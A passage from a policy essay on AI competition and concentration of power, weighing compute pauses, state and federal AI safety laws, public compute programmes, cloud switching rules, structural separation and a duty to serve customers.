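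A pause by the leading companies doesn't entrench them, since anyone else can use the time to catch up. One source said that pausing had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind. Security clearance requirements could entrench large companies, which have enough American staff to form a cleared team, while a university group may consist mostly of foreign students. The sources also said that some cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

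Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, had argued against slowing such research the day before the joint statement, which cites her. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports closer coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure of dangerous findings, but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, but her argument reflects how cryptographers have long worked.

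Her argument is strongest if others can soon make the same discoveries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sides with the government and calls code-breaking research a "huge national security issue". Both positions are compatible with a short delay while people replace vulnerable encryption. The government has publicly urged everyone to adopt the post-quantum standards, so a small firm can protect itself without knowing the weaknesses. But it will probably have to wait for its suppliers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

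Publishing the methods might not give small actors much power either. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough compute. If they are right, publication would help large attackers most. The new encryption, however, runs on ordinary computers and protects anyone who installs it.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he thinks the government handled the encryption findings well. Favouritism is easiest when decisions are secret, because a newcomer can't learn what standard its competitors had to meet.

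### Laws that exempt small developers

California and New York have tried to regulate AI while sparing smaller companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

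A revenue threshold greatly reduces the problem with fixed costs. If only firms with more than $500 million in revenue have to pay the $2 million in the earlier example, no firm pays more than 0.4% of its revenue. Amodei slightly exaggerates when he says SB 53 "completely" exempts companies below its revenue threshold. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold still has to publish basic information about it, report serious incidents and comply with whistleblower protections. But few small actors come near the computing threshold. The pooled training run for Covenant-72B used about a two-hundredth of that much compute, and Marin's planned run would use a fortieth.

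Thresholds can cover too few developers or too many. Under a revenue threshold, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell yet could train a very dangerous model and face only the lighter duties. A fixed computing threshold covers more developers over time. If Marin's training runs grew fivefold a year, as frontier runs have, they would pass 10²⁶ operations in a little over two years.

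### Approval before release

Several members of Congress want stronger federal rules, although none of their bills had become law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest towards licensing, because it would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would by contrast place heavier duties on larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

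Waiting for approval is itself a fixed cost. Suppose a review takes four months and a start-up with no other product spends $5 million a month. It would spend $20 million during the review without making a sale, while an established company could keep selling its previous model. Investors might also hesitate to fund a developer whose only product an official could reject.

The effect on newcomers would depend on which models count as advanced. If the threshold rose with the frontier, a challenger a few months behind could release its model without a review and would gain on the leaders while they waited for approval. If the threshold stayed at a fixed capability, more small developers would cross it as that capability became cheaper to build. An approval requirement could also rule out open weights if the regulator insisted that developers be able to withdraw a model after release.

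| Rule | Who has to comply | Burden on a small developer | Officials' discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers that train very large models, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | None for most, light for a few | Small, because developers write their own plans |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Little or none | Small, for the same reason |
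| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on size | Lighter than for the largest developers | Larger, because the government could block a model |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Developers of advanced models | A wait before release if its model counts as advanced | Large, because officials would approve each model |
| NSA clearances (under consideration) | People in the AI industry doing sensitive cryptography work | Possibly a clearance for each researcher | Large, because officials would vet each person |

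The laws that give officials the least discretion also give the most to the companies they regulate. Letting a developer write its own safety plan protects it from officials' arbitrary decisions, but a company that already had such a plan, as Anthropic did, has little to change.

### What Amodei and Sacks would each need to show

David Sacks accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", by which he means using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. This sense of "capture" differs from the one used for cloud companies and free software. He says a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers and are known for long queues. In his view, models would wait for approval while Chinese developers, who face no such requirement, moved ahead.

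Amodei argues that rules can favour challengers over established firms, citing revenue thresholds and Anthropic's proposals to test frontier models more strictly than weaker ones. He compares good regulation to a court system, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protects vulnerable people better than mob justice.

Anthropic has also faced the opposite accusation. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and put the company's business interests ahead of safety. Both critics think Anthropic is using its influence for its own benefit, but overly strict rules can keep out newcomers, while weak ones leave the public at risk and may help every developer. Evidence that a company shaped a law therefore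 doesn't by itself show that the law protects it from competition.

To support his claim, Amodei would have to show that smaller developers gain ground under rules like SB 53. One could check whether their share of customers' spending rises after such a law takes effect, compared with similar markets without one. The GDPR study suggests that an exemption may not be enough, since customers might still move to large companies they consider legally safer. He would also have to show that the thresholds survive lobbying. He supports an idea from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by them. A body funded by the largest AI companies could have the expertise a regulator needs, but smaller developers would have reason to worry about who ran it.

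Sacks would have to show that the rules keep out firms that could otherwise compete. His objection is stronger against the MONITOR Act than against the state laws, which have no queue and mostly exempt small developers. He would also need to compare licensing with what the government already does. Officials forced Fable 5 off the market in an afternoon, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A published standard with a right of appeal could give newcomers more protection than they have now. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its safety rules, even though large chains probably comply more easily and have better political connections.

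However, a frontier AI company costs far more to start than a restaurant, so the comparison is little help in estimating how many such companies there could be. A $2 million compliance bill would add about 50% to the estimated $4 million cost of A.X K1's main training run, which could deter a developer of that size if no exemption applied. The same bill would be negligible for a newcomer trying to match Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which is nearly $10 billion a quarter. That newcomer would still have to obtain the chips even if every AI regulation were abolished.

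## Limits on the owners of compute

Governments can act on chips and their owners directly. They can buy computing capacity for people who have little, make it easier to leave a cloud provider, require providers to serve everyone, or restrict what the largest developers do. None of these measures would support all five premises, and several address the same one.

### Public compute

Public compute is processing capacity that a government pays for and lets others use. It helps make the first premise true, that small actors make real use of capable models, because a university group with a free copy of Kimi K3 still needs chips to run it.

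The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in 2024. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes it as a resource for the country's scientific community, including researchers, educators, students, start-ups and small businesses. A group outside that community, such as a tenants' union, would probably not qualify.

*The NAIRR Pilot*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated the pilot's initial capacity at 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 5,000 H100s. Google had roughly a thousand times as much at the end of 2025. At 32 H100s per copy, the pilot could have run about 150 private copies of K3. With all its chips on a single training run at 40% of peak speed, it would have needed more than ten years to match the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4. NAIRR may have grown since, but it would have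 to be hundreds of times larger to compete with a hyperscaler.

NSF says NAIRR has supported more than 800 research projects, and in September 2026 it announced a permanent operations centre for the programme. Bruch (2026) reports that the centre will receive $35 million over five years. That is $7 million a year, about what 12 median OpenAI researchers would spend on AI at October's rate, although the centre's money pays for coordination and support.

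Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that universities need enough capacity to test companies' claims without depending on those companies. NAIRR only partly provides that independence because it also relies on more than 25 private partners, including large technology companies.

The European programme is much more ambitious, but nobody has built it yet. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) announces a call for bids from groups of companies and public bodies to build up to seven large AI data centres. Industry will lead the projects, and the EU and national governments will buy computing time for public and private users in the participating countries, especially start-ups and smaller firms.

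Four of the EU's seven planned AI data centres would have 25,000 to 75,000 chips each and the other three would have 40,000 to 100,000 each, according to E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*. If each of these 220,000 to 600,000 chips is worth three H100s, the centres would have 660,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents in total, compared with Google's five million at the end of 2025. But EuroHPC will choose the winners in early 2027, and they will then have about 18 months to start operating. If Google only doubled its compute every year, it would have about 28 million H100-equivalents by mid-2028, and the seven centres together would have 2% to 6% as much.

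A centre with 100,000 such chips could still repeat Grok 4's training run in about seven weeks, so a European group with enough time on one could train a strong open model without waiting for Moonshot to publish its next one. It would not be a frontier model, because frontier training runs will probably be much larger by then.

Small actors would have to share these centres with paying customers. The governments are to serve as an anchor customer, a large early buyer whose commitment persuades others to invest. EuroHPC expects more than €20 billion in private investment. Agence Europe reports that each of the four smaller projects can get up to €100 million from the EU at first and up to €400 million later.

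The centres will probably also depend on American suppliers. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the hardware, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. European users would therefore be less vulnerable to a dispute with Amazon but still exposed to American chip rules.

Apart from its size, the main objection to public compute is that it lets governments choose who uses it. An official could favour a fashionable research field or turn down a group that criticises the government. Vouchers that users could spend at any cloud provider would give officials less control over individual projects. But while chips are scarce, vouchers would push up rental prices, so part of the subsidy would go to the hyperscalers.

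### Rules that make it easier to leave a cloud

Cloud switching rules address the fourth premise, that nobody can cut small actors off and that the gains from free models don't go to the owners of clouds. These rules limit the obstacles a provider can put in the way of customers who want to leave. One obstacle is the egress fee, a charge for moving data out of a cloud. Another is that customers have to rewrite software that works only with the provider's databases or login system.

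Suppose a cloud provider charges 5 cents per gigabyte to transfer data out. Moving K3's weights would cost $78, and the customer could instead download them again from Hugging Face. Moving 500 terabytes of the customer's own records would cost $25,000. Open weights make the model easy to move, but the cost of moving its data may still keep the customer with that provider.

CSIS's *Brussels vs. Brussels* explains that the EU's Data Act already covers egress fees, switching costs and interoperability, with some provisions phasing in until 2027. The European Commission now wants to go further by applying the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on dominant technology platforms, to the two largest cloud services in the EU.

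The European Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure in November 2025. In June 2026 it told both companies its preliminary view that their clouds are "gatekeepers", even though neither meets the law's usual numerical thresholds. The Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their entrenched customers and high switching costs. It adds that their AI tools and partnerships have become decisive when customers choose a cloud, and that both companies seem to keep much of the new demand for AI within their own services.

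*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission had drafted a final decision for November, although the date could slip. The Commission did not appear to have announced a decision by early December. If it confirms its view that AWS and Azure are gatekeepers, the companies will have six months to comply. They would have to let customers move their data, make their services work with competing ones and stop favouring their own products. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide sales, or 20% for repeated violations.

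Amazon argues that the Data Act is enough and that more rules could deter investment in Europe. Foo reports in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units Big Tech gatekeeper rules* that Microsoft objects that the Commission is ignoring Google's growing power. Microsoft benefits from that argument but has a point, because the case leaves out Google, which owns the most AI compute. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, worries that the "gatekeeper" label will come to mean only that a company is big.

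Britain has taken a gentler approach. On March 31, 2026, its competition authority accepted non-binding commitments from Amazon and Microsoft on egress fees and interoperability, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*. The authority also decided not to investigate the two clouds formally, which Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* calls a surprise. Comparing the two approaches should eventually give some evidence on whether customers switch more when the rules are binding.

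Rules that make it easier to switch cloud providers help most when another provider has spare chips. During a shortage, a customer that is free to leave may find the same high price everywhere.

### Exclusive partnerships and separate companies

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity, so their contracts with cloud companies affect how much is left for others. A cloud company might demand exclusive rights to sell a developer's model, or a developer might reserve most of a cloud company's new chips for years. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) warns that preferential access, bundling and long-term ties can turn computing power into a lasting barrier to competition.

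A regulator could ban exclusive sales, limit the length of contracts or require large clouds to keep some capacity for short-term customers. If a cloud with a million chips had to offer 5% of them in small blocks, those 50,000 chips could run about 6,000 copies of K3 on eight-chip B300 servers. But long contracts help finance data centres, because banks lend more readily to a builder that already has a customer. The EU is relying on this effect when it offers to be an anchor customer.

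Separation goes further by forbidding a company from owning both a large cloud and a leading model business. Google, for example, might have to sell Google DeepMind. The cloud company would then have less reason to give one developer lower prices or earlier access to chips. Separation would also have to cover investments, since Amazon both supplies Anthropic with compute and owns part of it.

*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) describes a precedent, the 1956 settlement between the US government and the telephone monopoly AT&T. AT&T had to license its more than 7,800 patents free of charge and stay out of industries other than telecommunications. Economists found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%, and that small and medium-sized companies produced a significant share of it. AT&T had held back inventions such as the answering machine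 because they might have hurt its existing business.

This precedent applies better to models than to chips. A thousand companies can use the same patent or the same model weights at once, but while one company is using a chip's full capacity, no other company can use that chip. Splitting Google would still leave its five million H100-equivalents with one company, so separation does little to support the second premise, that small actors gain power relative to large ones.

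The main objection to breaking up firms is that it may raise costs. A company that designs chips, runs data centres and trains models can design them to work together, and its model business doesn't have to pay a cloud provider's profit margin. Corrigan also notes that AT&T's monopoly profits helped fund its research laboratory, Bell Labs, and that too much competition can reduce innovation. However, OpenAI used about as much compute as Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 while owning very little of it. A leading developer evidently doesn't need to be part of the company that owns its compute, although a ban on cloud providers investing in developers would have made it harder for Anthropic to raise money.

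### A duty to serve every lawful customer

Common carriage is an old rule that requires businesses such as railways and telephone companies to serve all lawful customers on equal terms. A railway that also owned a coal mine, for example, could not refuse to carry a competitor's coal. Applied to AI, the rule would address the fear of being cut off from compute. Brookings argues that a similar principle of non-discriminatory access let anyone with an idea launch a product on the internet. *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, argues for "cloud neutrality".

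Unlike a telephone company, which can carry a call without knowing what the callers are planning, an AI provider generates the answers itself, and the public expects it to refuse to help with a cyberattack. Suppose its monitoring flags 20 accounts, and it knows that one belongs to a criminal but not which one. If it had no duty to serve customers, it would probably close all 20, since it would lose little revenue. If it had to show that a customer was more likely than not breaking the law, it would have to keep all 20 open, because each account has only a 5% chance of being the criminal's.

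A duty to serve all lawful uses could also stop compute owners from enforcing their own terms. Microsoft disabled some of Unit 8200's services because Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. If the surveillance was legal in Israel, a strict duty to serve might have required the company to keep providing those services.

A narrower duty could let providers restrict dangerous uses as long as they published the restrictions and applied them equally to everyone, including their own affiliates and competitors. In the example of the 20 accounts, the provider could block security-related requests from all of them for a few days while an independent reviewer examined the evidence. Honest customers among them would keep the rest of the service. The limits in Claude Fable 5 would have broken this rule because they were hidden from users.

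Such a duty need not apply to every provider. Marciniak thinks private control is most dangerous when people need a service, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions, and can't effectively challenge those decisions. Customers can easily replace a small host that competes with nine others to sell K3, but a hyperscaler might meet all four conditions.

The duty fits renting chips better than selling answers, because the cloud owner is less involved in what a customer's program does. But a criminal could then rent chips to run an open model with its refusals removed, so cloud owners would still need to check customers' identities and act on evidence of a crime.

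A rule requiring equal terms also wouldn't give customers equal amounts of compute. If OpenAI and a small firm pay the same hourly price for a chip, OpenAI can still rent thousands of times as many. When chips are scarce, the rule would have to include a way to allocate them, and selling to the highest bidder would favour the largest customers.

### Fair institutions and slower leaders

Amodei's proposals concern the developers of the most capable models. In his reply to Baker, he argues that good institutions can "vest power in ideas rather than people". The tenant's dispute with the property company shows how this might work. Suppose the law limits rent increases to 3% a year and the company demands 10%. The tenant needs only her lease and the company's letter to prove her case, and the company can't change the result by using a thousand AI agents. When a rule is clear, a small actor can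 win by meeting a fixed standard instead of having to outcompete its opponent.

Vague rules do this less well. If the law said only that increases must be "reasonable", the company's agents could search for favourable precedents, and the contest would return. Large companies can also use their resources to influence the law itself, so fair institutions still depend on the fifth premise, that small actors can act together.

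Anthropic's proposed rules would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The government could block risky models. The proposal includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to keep companies from choosing the most lenient one. Courts and competitors could learn from the published reports about capabilities that a company might otherwise keep to itself.

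Amodei also wants to slow the best models without constraining developers who are catching up. This would make the third premise, that small actors don't fall steadily further behind, more likely to hold. The frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and open models trail by about four months, or nearly 5 points. If the leaders slowed to 7 points a year and the others continued at 14, the gap would close in about eight months. It would take longer if the others had been improving partly by distilling the leaders' models.

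A limit that slowed the frontier would leave companies with their chips. A company that can't train a stronger model can use them to run more copies of its current one, much as OpenAI moved work to other models when it restricted Astra. Slowing the leaders could therefore narrow the gap in model quality but preserve or even increase their advantage in contests decided by volume. The limit would also have to cover models a company uses only internally. Otherwise the gap would appear to close while the company privately kept its lead.

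### What each measure needs from open weights

Of these measures, only public compute depends heavily on open weights. A public data centre can't run Claude or GPT unless the developer supplies the weights, so without open models its users would have to train their own.

| Measure | Premise it helps most | If all leading models are closed | If strong open models exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute | Small actors get real use | Users can mainly train their own models | Users can run and fine-tune published models |
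| Cloud switching rules | Clouds can't cut users off or keep the gains | Customers can move data, but need the developer's consent to use its model elsewhere | Customers can take the model with them |
| Separating clouds from models | Clouds can't cut users off or keep the gains | Competing developers get fairer access to chips | Hosts of open models get fairer access too |
| Duty to serve | Clouds and developers can't cut users off | Most valuable for access to models | Most valuable for access to chips |
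| Slowing only the leaders | Small actors don't fall further behind | Smaller closed developers can catch up | Anyone with enough chips can run a model that has caught up |
| Rules for leading developers | Small actors gain power relative to large ones | Regulators can require changes to a model in use | Regulators can't recall downloaded copies |

### A government strong enough to restrain the owners

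A government that can inspect the largest data centres, block models and decide who gets computing time also has much of what it would need to dominate everyone else. Transferring control of compute from five companies to one president would concentrate power further, and *AI-Enabled Coups* names heads of state among the people most likely to misuse advanced AI.

Dividing the oversight of AI among several institutions reduces the danger of concentrating power in the government. A legislature could write the standards, an agency could assign evaluators, and a court could decide whether to block a model. The government's own AI systems would have to follow the same rules, because exempting the army or the police would give the state capabilities that nobody else could check. Public compute could belong to several universities or countries, as the European plan partly allows, so that no single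 official could cut off every user.

These safeguards take time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow. Even if the European Commission had kept to its November date, Amazon and Microsoft would not have had to comply until about 18 months after the investigations began. The US government shut down Fable in an afternoon, but without such safeguards. Emergency powers that expire unless a judge extends them would be a compromise. Officials could still act wrongly for a few days, though, and the judge would need technical experts who didn't work for either side.
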